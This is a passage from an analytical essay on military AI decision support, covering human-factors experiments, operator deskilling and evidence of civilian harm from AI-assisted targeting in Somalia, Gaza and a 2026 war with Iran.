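The AI group's advantage was clearest on questions with short factual answers, such as how many people the gas had injured. It also scored slightly higher on questions that called for longer arguments from ambiguous evidence, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest benefit there. Still, the results suggest that the tools mainly helped people find information.

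Two trick questions show how such a tool can add to the work of checking. The first was which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack. None had, but the AI search gave a wrong answer because it always found some passage that might fit the question. The second was what signs there were of a conventional explosion without a release of gas. The articles contained no evidence of this, but the search again gave a wrong answer.

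A user can check a claim that something happened by opening the article the software cites, but may have to read all 50 articles to check that none of them supports a claim. Similarly, one video frame could prove that villagers are near the trucks, but if the software reported no sign of them, the captain would have to watch a great deal of video to be reasonably sure that they are not there.

In the last five minutes, participants rated how likely various statements were to be true and how confident they were in the evidence. The AI group's likelihood ratings were closer to the experts' (p = .047), but the group was no more confident than the other one. That caution seems reasonable, since people who have had half an hour know they may have missed something.

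Nitzl and colleagues did not measure speed and workload separately. They suggest that AI saved time, based on comparing the experts' time with the AI group's half-hour, but this is weak evidence because the researchers also stopped the group without AI after half an hour. The AI group may have worked faster or done better work with the same effort. In a later survey, the AI group's members rated the likely gain in speed at 3.9 out of 5, though three had stopped using the labels after noticing mistakes, such as people labelled as places. Several others overlooked functions they would have found useful because there were so many.

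### Displays designed around how officers think

The US Navy had tried to reduce this kind of load in the 1990s with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. It followed two disasters involving American warships. The captain of the Vincennes had fired on an airliner, and the captain of the Stark had held fire against an aircraft that then attacked. A display that only made officers quicker or only made them slower to shoot would have made one of those mistakes more likely.

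In early tests, experienced officers using the navy's existing displays mixed up track numbers and remembered climbing aircraft as descending, much as people on the Vincennes had done. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison report in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that most errors were omissions, such as failing to take a defensive measure, and that they often occurred because officers had too much to do at once.

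The researchers distinguish between command displays, which give users instructions without reasons, and status displays, which show what is happening and why it matters. An officer instructed to engage an aircraft has to work backwards from the order to the facts that might justify it, whereas a status display presents the facts first. The researchers cite an earlier experiment in which people with status displays performed better, which the experimenters attributed to not having to reason backwards. The need to reason backwards helps to explain why it can take minutes to check a recommendation that takes one second to read.

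The TADMUS prototype therefore consisted mainly of status displays for a ship's captain and the officer who directs its weapons. One graphed an aircraft's height and distance over time, with the ranges of both sides' weapons, so the officers didn't have to remember whether it had been climbing. Another showed the earliest and latest times each planned response would work, and which responses the crew had already made. A third listed the evidence for and against the software's assessment of an aircraft, along with the assumptions an officer would have to accept. Officers could always call up the raw data.

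Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, tested the displays in a simulator with eight teams of experts. Each team went through four crowded, ambiguous peacekeeping scenarios, two with its usual equipment alone and two with the new displays added, for 32 runs in all.

Teams using the new displays identified significantly more of the important aircraft and ships in the early and middle parts of a scenario (p < .05). There was little difference by the end, perhaps because the dangers had become obvious. Teams with the displays were also significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats. They were no more likely to issue warnings or aim radar at other craft, actions that could have provoked those craft, so the displays did not simply make the officers more aggressive.

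The teams also had less need to exchange basic information by voice. They asked fewer questions about a track's speed, height, electronic signals and identity, but questions about its position on the map did not become less common. The tested displays were not linked to the map, so this pattern is what one would expect if officers were using the displays. Morrison and colleagues recommended linking the displays to the map.

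The researchers also concluded that the displays helped reduce workload, but they report no direct measure of it. Officers looked at the displays in 66 per cent of the observations, so some of the effort saved on talking may have gone into looking. The researchers could not establish which displays helped, and they do not report how teams performed when the software assessed a threat incorrectly. *Application of Cognitive Load Theory*, a later paper, proposes the kind of measure that would have been useful here, "team decision efficiency", which draws on both individual workload and team performance.

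NATO addresses the same problem with rules for writing assessments. Its 2016 procedures for intelligence, which Nitzl and colleagues used in their experiment, require analysts to state the likelihood of an uncertain event on a five-step scale and to grade their confidence separately, according to the quality of the evidence. The procedures cover intelligence assessments in general rather than AI-assisted plans specifically, but software could follow them. "Artillery preparation, likely, low confidence" would show the captain that the evidence is thin and deserves a closer look, but not which part is thin. The TADMUS list of evidence and assumptions would show which part, but it would take longer to read, and officers valued it mostly when the data conflicted and they had time.

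### The triage trap

Even a well-designed display doesn't settle which cases reach the officer. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, argues that software which decides what commanders see can make their choices for them. He imagines a commander whose aircraft have a few minutes of fuel left and whose screen shows a single building highlighted by AI. The commander can approve or reject the strike, but never sees the other possible targets that the software filtered out.

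Talbert separates this from automation bias, which he takes to mean giving too much weight to one of several visible options. The distinction is less clear than he suggests, since automation bias also covers errors of omission, but he is right that the remedies differ. Training the captain to be sceptical won't bring back an explanation the software discarded before the captain looked. The software has to show rival explanations, other targets and its uncertainty, even if that takes longer.

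Talbert argues that speed makes this worse. When software finds targets faster than people can verify them, organisations start to treat human judgement as the bottleneck. Staff say that "the AI already checked that", and approval becomes a formality. Each step is plausible, but Talbert has little evidence that they follow one another in practice. One of his examples is the Patriot missile crews who contributed to shooting down two friendly aircraft in 2003, but he concedes that those crews could see the contradicting information and gave it too little weight.

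His own experience in a training exercise fits the argument better. He was playing the enemy side, which was using AI to search hotel camera feeds for a member of the opposing team. The man left by a side exit with his head down, wearing a simple disguise, and the software ranked that camera below others with better matches. An analyst found him by rewinding the footage and noticing his uneven walk. The analyst checked only because data from another sensor suggested the man had left the building, and the search took time.

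Talbert proposes several ways to slow down the decisions that matter most. The person who finds a target should not be the one who authorises the strike. Analysts should record their own view before they see the software's confidence score, but they would already have seen its recommendation, so their view would not be fully independent. Questioning a target should take no more clicks than approving it, and whoever authorises a strike should write one sentence explaining why.

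Talbert acknowledges that these measures add work. At 15 seconds each, 1,000 sentences would take more than four person-hours to write, about a fifth of the time 20 reviewers have in an hour. People in a hurry would probably start pasting in the same sentence. He would therefore keep the measures for deliberate strikes and relax them when seconds matter, as in missile defence.

### Where does the saved time go?

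The usual reply to worries about pace is that software lets people spend less time on easy cases and more on hard ones. Talbert accepts that this can happen, and the arithmetic supports it. Twenty reviewers with 1,000 recommendations an hour have an average of 72 seconds for each. But if 900 are easy and take ten seconds each, the reviewers have ten and a half minutes for each of the other 100.

This works only if someone can tell the hard cases from the easy ones in advance. If the sensors had registered only vehicles, the trucks carrying villagers would look easy and get ten seconds. Software could sort the cases by its own confidence, but then its confident mistakes would go into the fast pile. Thoroughly checking a random sample of that pile would give an estimate of how many mistakes it contains. If 50 of the 900 each got six minutes, the hard cases would still get about seven and a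 half minutes each.

Organisations can also use the time saved to handle more cases. On a literal reading of Cukor's 97 per cent, a 100-minute task consists of 97 minutes of gathering and three of analysis. If software cut the gathering to seven minutes, the analyst could use the 100 minutes to handle one case with 93 minutes of thought, or ten cases with three minutes of thought each.

The available evidence leans towards decision support giving operators more cases to handle. The army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour is about volume, and with Maven's help US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. A former senior military official told Defense One (2026) that demand for targets rises in every conflict once the prepared list runs low: "Now you're demanding targets. Well, how fast can you generate targets?" Speed is also easier to reward than quality.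 *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, points out that "faster" is easy to measure and "better" is not.

None of this shows how much time reviewers spend on each case. TADMUS comes closest to direct evidence, because the researchers sorted what the teams said into categories. They thought that officers who no longer had to pass basic data around might spend more time discussing what an aircraft intended and how to respond. The officers exchanged less basic data, but the researchers found no difference in how much they discussed intentions and responses. The officers may have done the extra thinking silently, and they did recognise threats earlier.

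Armed forces could more easily find out whether decision support reduces the load on operators now that targets move through a single digital system. They could record how long reviewers keep each case open, whether reviewers look at the original video, and how often they reject a recommendation. They could then compare these measures for routine and difficult cases before and after the number of recommendations rises. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon is monitoring how AI tools affect the people who use them.

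## Do people lose skills when the system holds the knowledge?

Armed forces could also find out what their staff can still do when the system is off. Suppose the captain in the brigade headquarters has used the software every night for two years, and then enemy jamming cuts the connection. Another column halts beside a village, and the captain has to assess it without the software.

### How automation removes practice

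*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, is the classic account of this problem. Engineers automate a plant partly because they think its operators are unreliable. But they leave the operators the tasks they cannot work out how to automate, including taking over when something goes wrong.

Watching a machine do a job does not maintain the skills needed to do it. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few small adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has only watched for a long time may start to overshoot too. Knowledge also fades, because people most easily recall what they use often, and they learn by acting and seeing what happens. A breakdown usually takes more skill to handle than normal running. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift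 to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't get that time.

The captain could lose practice in this way even if the software never failed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a captain without software would assess 200 halted columns in one posting and later learn the truth about 50. If software handles the 180 easiest, the captain assesses 20 and learns the truth about perhaps five. Those 20 are also the strangest cases, so the captain sees few ordinary halts and will find it harder to notice an abnormal one.

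Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool, and it is often sensible. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots taking off from US aircraft carriers. The navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they can. Under their manual, "the pilot should attempt to remain out of the loop" while monitoring the launch closely.

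Losing a skill matters only if someone will still need it. The captain could probably forget how to calculate the firing time for a minefield without much harm. Forgetting how to read a drone video would be more serious, because the captain checks the software's advice against the video and would depend on it during jamming.

People may not notice they are losing skills while the software still works. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of accounting staff who had relied for years on a system for managing fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. Their loss of skill became apparent only after the system was gone.

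Automation can also free people to think. Bainbridge cites research in which pilots reported planning in less depth under autopilot when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but in more depth when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The researchers suggested that the autopilot gave them time to think about other things. These reports concern pilots' thinking during a flight and do not show how years of using an autopilot affect their skill.

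### Losing a skill, never learning it, and moral deskilling

The absent major learned to read columns before the software arrived, so if the major stops practising, a refresher course may bring back much of the skill. A captain who has used the software since training never learned the skill, so a refresher course could not restore it.

Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. An armed force could likewise get good results from decision support for ten years because its users had learned the job without it, and discover only as they retired that their replacements lacked the same skills.

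Moral judgement may fade in a similar way. *The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013) follows Aristotle in holding that people acquire it by practice. Someone learning to be honest starts by telling the truth under an honest person's guidance, and eventually can judge whom to tell, when and how much. Vallor argues that soldiers learn restraint by making decisions about force, and she calls the loss of such abilities moral deskilling. A captain who knows the law on proportionality by heart could still never have had to decide whether the risk to a particular village was too great.

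Vallor writes mainly about autonomous weapons and automated cyber defence, but her argument also applies to people who must be able to reject a system's advice. She holds that someone fit to overrule a decision must have made many similar ones and been corrected by people who already had the skill. This is too strong for some tasks. A person who would take an hour to find a truck in drone footage can see immediately that the software has labelled a tractor as a truck. Her claim is more convincing for proportionality, which the captain cannot check by looking at the video.

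Vallor also thinks that losing moral skill would be bad even if machines made equally good decisions. People who care only about results may disagree, and she accepts that any reduction in civilian deaths must count. The practical argument is stronger for decision support, because armed forces justify these systems by saying that a person can overrule them. Vallor treats deskilling as an empirical question that depends on how people use a technology, but she offers no measurements. She acknowledges that rigid templates and decision trees could cause moral deskilling even without automation.

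### Who corrects the next generation of captured knowledge?

Someone has to notice when the major's rule about spread-out columns goes out of date. A captain who learned about columns mainly from the software would be less likely to notice, because the captain's idea of a normal column comes from that rule.

Retraining the software on newer records might not help. Suppose captains accept its label in 95 of 100 cases, and the army uses their decisions as examples of expert judgement. Some captains will have checked the video and agreed, while others clicked "accept" without looking, and the records may not show the difference. The software would then be trained on its own earlier answers as if experts had confirmed them. Tacit knowledge would decline most, since people keep it only by practising.

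Language models could make the records still less useful. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* describes a March 2026 Air Force Research Laboratory paper warning that wide use of these models can make people's writing and reasoning more alike. Morteza Dehghani, who helped write the paper, said this could discourage experienced analysts from using the intuitive methods that help them spot rare exceptions. Reports that analysts wrote with the same model might therefore contain fewer of the odd observations that a later officer would need.

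### What happened to Polish doctors after AI arrived?

The most direct measurements of deskilling come from medicine, but there are few. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study.

That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), looked at doctors who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen, and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI from about three months before the software's introduction with those from the three months after.

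The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 of these examinations. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days without the software, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5; p = .0089). The effect remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

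However, the mix of patients may also have changed, because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Even on days with the software, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, less than before it arrived, although such software usually raises the rate. The doctors' own detection may have fallen by more than the software added, but a change in the patients could also have lowered the rates both with and without the software.

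Five of the 19 doctors accounted for most of the fall. Their rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent. The rate for the other 14 fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, which was not a statistically significant change. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average, so chance may explain part of the drop. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, but advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could have missed a real difference.

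The doctors also seem unlikely to have forgotten how to find adenomas, since they had an average of nearly 28 years' experience and still did almost half of their examinations without the software. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and focused when working without it. An earlier experiment found that doctors moved their eyes less while using such software. A captain with the same habit could miss villagers in a video on the first night of jamming, but might recover much sooner than someone who had lost the skill.

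### What happened when doctors stopped using AI?

A Norwegian trial supports the idea that the effect is temporary. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the Norwegian and Polish rates are not directly comparable.

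| Examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. After both groups stopped using it, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting level. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been before they used the software (95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That range is consistent with a modest loss, but not with one as large as in Poland, where the comparable figure was 0.69.

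Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that deskilling may disappear over time once people stop using the software. Their own trial was small, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. Those doctors also gained more than a year of experience during the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill. All 13 used the software for months rather than for most of a career.

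### How far do these results apply to combat?

The endoscopy studies are most relevant to people who search drone video or satellite images, because the work is similar. They are less relevant to planning a brigade attack, for which the study of accounting staff may be a closer comparison. Doctors examine hundreds of patients a year, and a laboratory can tell them whether a growth they removed was an adenoma. Officers at war get less practice and much worse feedback, so they would probably find it harder to recover a lost skill. But danger might keep them more attentive than a doctor on a routine day.

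There is more evidence about how language models affect the effort of staff who use them than about how they affect skill. According to Washington Technology, researchers at the Wharton business school found in January 2026 that users of these models spent less and less time checking results. They relied on a model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper the following month found that a popular chatbot made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. These findings suggest that people practise less when a model is available, but they do not measure how well those people would do without one.

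None of the military experiments described so far measured people's unaided skill before and after months of using a system. The West Point cadets, the Australian cadets and the German intelligence students each took part in a short test. The argument that decision support will deskill officers therefore depends on Bainbridge's plausible mechanism and on conflicting civilian results.

### Can a system teach its users?

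Software that holds expert knowledge could also pass it on. *Contrastive Explanations* tested this with 628 American adults. Participants read about invented people and chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for each. They did five cases alone, 14 with or without AI advice depending on their group, and then five more alone to measure what they had learned.

Most explanations list the reasons for the software's choice, but a contrastive explanation shows why that choice is better than the one the user probably has in mind. To produce it, Buçinca and colleagues trained one model on an exercise expert's choices and another on the choices of ordinary people. For each case, software compared the expert's option with the wrong answer people were likely to give, factor by factor, and a language model wrote an explanation covering only the differences. In one invented case, Natalie is 62 and wants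 stronger muscles and more flexibility. The explanation was that many people would choose resistance training for her, which may build more muscle, but that pilates is better for flexibility.

After adjustment for initial performance, people who had received contrastive explanations got 47 per cent of the final cases right, compared with 39 per cent for those who had received ordinary explanations (p = .02) and 32 per cent for those who had worked without AI. The difference between ordinary explanations and no AI was not statistically significant. While using the software, people with contrastive explanations were about as accurate as those with ordinary ones, so learning more did not make their decisions worse.

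The captain's software could use the same method. It might explain that many officers would suspect artillery because the trucks are spread out, but that drivers on this front now spread out whenever drones are nearby. The captain would learn something that also helps when the software is off. Captured knowledge would then partly serve as training material, though the army would need to record common mistakes as well as expert decisions.

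The experiment lasted one session and used beginners, so it shows that people can learn from a system but not that experts keep their skills while using one. The explanations also did not protect people from bad advice. With either kind of explanation, people followed the software in 58 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. A system that still contained the major's outdated rule could therefore teach it persuasively to every new captain.

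Evidence from medicine is mixed here too. The less experienced Norwegian doctors did better while they used AI but showed no clear benefit afterwards. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who trained with AI did better in later examinations than those who trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, who may have differed in ability from the start.

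Dobos and colleagues, writing in the Australian Army Journal, question whether soldiers will pay attention to the software. Both the hopes and the fears about its effect on ethical decisions assume that they will. The cadets in their experiment apparently ignored it, and people who ignore a system go on exercising their own judgement. But the experiment was one session with software that only labelled objects. Cadets who had used a reliable system for a year might behave differently, particularly if it recommended whether to shoot.

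Dobos and colleagues still regard moral deskilling as a serious long-term risk. They add that it could persist after soldiers return to civilian life, where they will face hard choices without a machine to advise them.

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, Vallor (2014) suggests that software could build moral skill by pointing out morally important features of a battlefield or by giving soldiers feedback on their decisions. For example, it could show the captain that they ask for a second drone pass less often towards the end of a shift. Vallor warns, however, that market and cultural forces do not currently favour such uses.

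### Practice without the system

Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Similarly, the captain could spend half an hour of a 12-hour shift on old cases with known outcomes, judging each one before seeing how it turned out. At six minutes a case, the captain would judge five cases a shift, or 100 in 20 shifts. This practice would give the captain clearer feedback than most real decisions do, without putting anyone at risk.

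These sessions could also help with knowledge capture. If the army stored unaided judgements separately from decisions made with the software, it would have fresh examples that the software had not influenced. A growing gap between the two could be an early warning that either the officers' judgement or the captured knowledge had become unreliable.

Simulators can let officers practise rarer situations, such as a network failure during an attack. Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so trainers should teach general ways of solving problems rather than fixed responses. Vallor doubts that simulations have enough moral weight to develop real virtue. She may be right, but peacetime armies have always had to train officers mainly through exercises. It is more useful to compare officers who practise hard choices in a simulator with officers who leave those choices to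 software and never practise them.

Rotation would move officers between posts with and without the software. The endoscopy studies offer a rough guide to how long they should spend away from it. The Polish doctors switched between working with and without AI from day to day, and apparently did worse on the days without it. The Norwegian doctors stopped using AI altogether and showed no clear loss of skill. The studies differed in too many ways to be conclusive, but they suggest that occasional days without the software may not be enough.

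### What institutions would have to change

Officers can't arrange most of this for themselves. If an army uses software to cut its staff, the remaining officers won't have a spare half-hour to practise, and the junior posts where people used to learn may disappear. A brigade commander who gives a captain time to practise loses that working time now, while the benefit may go to another unit ten years later. The army as a whole would have to protect those posts and the practice time, even when software could do the work more cheaply.

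Kahn argues that armed forces are unusually well placed to make such changes because they control their users' training, procedures and doctrine and can test systems before using them. However, a former senior military official told Washington Technology that safeguards to keep users sharp may not be in place "because of the pace and the urgency" of deploying the models. The official also guessed that AI companies have only one or two people on site, if any, to help daily users.

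Vallor would go further and limit automated warfare to situations in which human judgement is consistently and seriously inadequate, leaving soldiers other opportunities to exercise moral judgement. Defence against a missile salvo might qualify, but advice on whether to strike a halted column probably would not. This limit would protect skill better than training alone, but an army would lose some speed.

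Training costs are harder to justify when a system works well, but Bainbridge observed that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. An army also cannot rely on officers to report that they are losing their skills. In the experiment on exercise advice, people's sense of their own competence was unrelated to how much they had learned.

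Regular tests without the system would be more reliable. An army could test officers before they receive the software and again each year, and compare them with officers in units that receive it later. It would have to start soon, because no comparison group will remain once every unit has the software.

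## What happened in wars where these systems were used?

Experiments cannot reproduce a decision in which a mistake kills people, so the best evidence should come from wars. Armed forces keep most of that evidence secret, but journalists, UN investigators and groups that record civilian deaths have uncovered some of it for US strikes in Somalia, Israel's war in Gaza, and the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. They can often establish what a bomb hit and whom it killed, but rarely what the software recommended, who approved it or how long that person took.

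### Project Maven in Somalia

The Pentagon created Project Maven in 2017 to find people and vehicles in drone video with software. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the first models reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia that December. In Somalia they went to Baledogle, an airbase where US special forces were stationed during a long campaign against the armed group al-Shabaab. The models marked objects in the video, and people still decided what the objects were and whether to attack them.

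Shabibi's analysis is a joint project of the news site The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm. It compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before the models arrived with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, and the last row of the table is calculated from them.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
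|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the extra deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than before. The other 19 extra deaths reflect a higher average number of deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly nine in 64 to at least 31 in 153, but with so few strikes, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

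The rules for strikes had also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Private contractors also took on more of the work. These changes could have led to more strikes, and more harm per strike, without any AI.

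The timing further weakens the comparison. Mail & Guardian's *Civilian body count grows as US intensifies its war in Somalia* (2019) describes an Amnesty International report that dates the surge in bombing from early 2017, when Trump took office. The "before" period therefore includes most of the first year of heavier bombing, so it is not a reliable record of what happened under the old rules.

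Adjusting for the number of strikes would not isolate the effect of AI. If Maven found targets that analysts would have missed, it led to some of the extra strikes, and comparing deaths per strike would leave out the deaths they caused. But if commanders would have ordered just as many strikes without Maven, it caused none of the increase. To find out which happened, researchers would have to compare strikes that used the models with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and The Intercept concedes that drawing significant conclusions about its role is "nigh impossible".

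The analysis therefore cannot show that Maven increased civilian harm. It supports Shabibi's narrower conclusion that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced it. Palantir, which joined the project after Google withdrew in 2018, told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Somali figures don't support that claim, though it may still be true.

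Even the number of deaths is disputed. In February 2020, US Africa Command acknowledged two civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, while Airwars counted between 71 and 139, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). Airwars' minimum for the four years in the table is now 104, more than its 2020 minimum for the whole period since 2007, so its researchers must have added cases or upgraded uncertain ones since 2020.

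Shabibi describes one attack in which Maven did play a part. In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and has never released the results of a second review.

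The software correctly detected a vehicle, and the detection could have saved the raiding party if the men inside had been fighters. The commander had to decide whether the vehicle was a threat, probably with very little time. Public accounts do not explain why the commander judged it hostile, or whether anyone could have checked again.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's military has used at least two AI systems to propose targets in Gaza. Gospel proposes buildings that militants may be using, and Lavender proposes people. Most of what is known about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), which draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. Officers chose the score above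 which a person became a target, so lowering it produced more targets.

The army approved general use of the lists about two weeks into the war, according to these officers. Staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about a person's link to Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. After that, reviewers did not have to examine the intelligence behind each name. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

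A check of that kind would catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a fighter's name or had acquired a fighter's old phone, which were among the errors the officers described. The 90 per cent figure applies only to the threshold in use when staff took the sample. If officers later lowered the threshold to get more names, the share of mistakes probably rose.

The number of names does not by itself explain such short reviews. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 3,700 hours at six minutes each. Twenty reviewers working eight hours a day could finish the six-minute reviews in a little over three weeks. If the officer's account is typical, the army could have had longer reviews by accepting a slower start to the bombing or by assigning more reviewers.

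Israel disputes the account. The military told Abraham that it does not use AI to incriminate people, that its systems are only auxiliary tools, and that an analyst must independently confirm that each target is legitimate. In September 2026 it rejected similar claims made in the documentary *NAZA*, according to The Times of Israel's *Daily Briefing Sept. 14* (2026).

These positions conflict less than they seem to. An army can require an independent examination, and its reviewers can still complete it in 20 seconds. But one officer's habit does not show what hundreds of colleagues did, and the Israeli personnel tested in *Black Box Warfare* were wary of software. If the military logged when analysts opened and closed each file, publishing the range of times could largely settle the question.

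Later reporting has focused on the civilian deaths commanders were prepared to accept. The film *NAZA* is named after the Israeli military's abbreviation for civilians it expects to die in a strike, according to *İsrail'in Gazze'de sivilleri toplu halde bombalayan gizli bir sistem kullandığı belirtildi*, a report from Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı. In the film, people who served in the military describe a secret system for bombing Palestinians at night while they were with their families. Abraham is one of the film's two directors, so it is not fully independent confirmation of his earlier article. Mushtaha (2026) writes in *The moment a human life becomes ‘collateral damage’* that the film shows people were calculating and deciding how many residents of Gaza would die.

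Abraham's sources told him that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior fighter, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. Better reviews of the names would have prevented few of the deaths that the rules already allowed. Suppose the air force bombs 100 homes to kill 100 marked men, ten of whom are civilians marked by mistake, and each strike also kills five relatives (an invented figure). The strikes kill 510 civilians. A perfect review would cancel the ten mistaken strikes and save 60 of them. The other 450 would still die, because commanders had judged five civilian deaths per strike acceptable.

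The estimates that reviewers compared with these limits were also rough. According to Abraham, software took the number of people who normally lived in a house and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had left. In a half-empty neighbourhood, a house for ten people counted as holding five. But families tend to leave or stay together, so most of these houses would have held either ten people or none. The average could be correct while nearly every estimate was wrong. If the limit for a strike was eight deaths, all of these houses would pass, including those with ten people inside.

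A reviewer who saw only "five" could not know this without watching the house or ringing somebody nearby. The person who chose the formula had in effect made part of the proportionality judgement for thousands of strikes in advance.

In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI produced targets at unprecedented speed and made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The second point would hold even if each review took longer than 20 seconds, because a file with a name, a score and an estimate of civilian deaths looks like the record of a judgement whether or not anyone weighed its contents. It is harder to know how much less Israel would have bombed without AI. Commanders who accepted such high civilian losses might have used cruder target lists, although those lists would probably have had far fewer individual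 names.

### The Maven Smart System in the war with Iran

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the Maven Smart System helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and 13,000 within a month. By then Maven did much more than detect vehicles in video.

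A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't measure how long anyone had to decide, because many people work at once and planners can choose fixed sites such as air bases months before a war. The average for the rest of the month was about 400 targets a day. The published figures don't separate targets that Maven proposed from those that planners had already listed, or include the number of targets that officers rejected.

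Officials have described the results mostly in terms of speed. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, praised AI tools for helping leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The number of strikes supports the claim about speed. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence and that mistakes will follow. He gave no figures for review time, so this is an informed opinion. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* also credits AI with speeding up the campaign, and stresses that analysts must know when to question it.

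Feldstein's other criticism is that leaders confused the pace of strikes with progress towards victory. In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that the US military had mostly exhausted its list of targets, yet in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. Software that finds targets quickly can help determine whether a site is military, but no targeting system is built to judge whether destroying another thousand such sites would end the war. That judgement belongs to commanders and politicians, and a fast supply of targets may make it easier for them to put it off.

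### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) has identified 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, after earlier official reports of 168. The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs, though press accounts often call it a girls' school. By the prosecutor's count, 73 of the 120 pupils killed were boys.

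The school was closing when the missiles came. Teachers had heard that the war had begun and were calling parents to collect their children. Many of the parents said that half an hour or less passed between the first notice and the strike.

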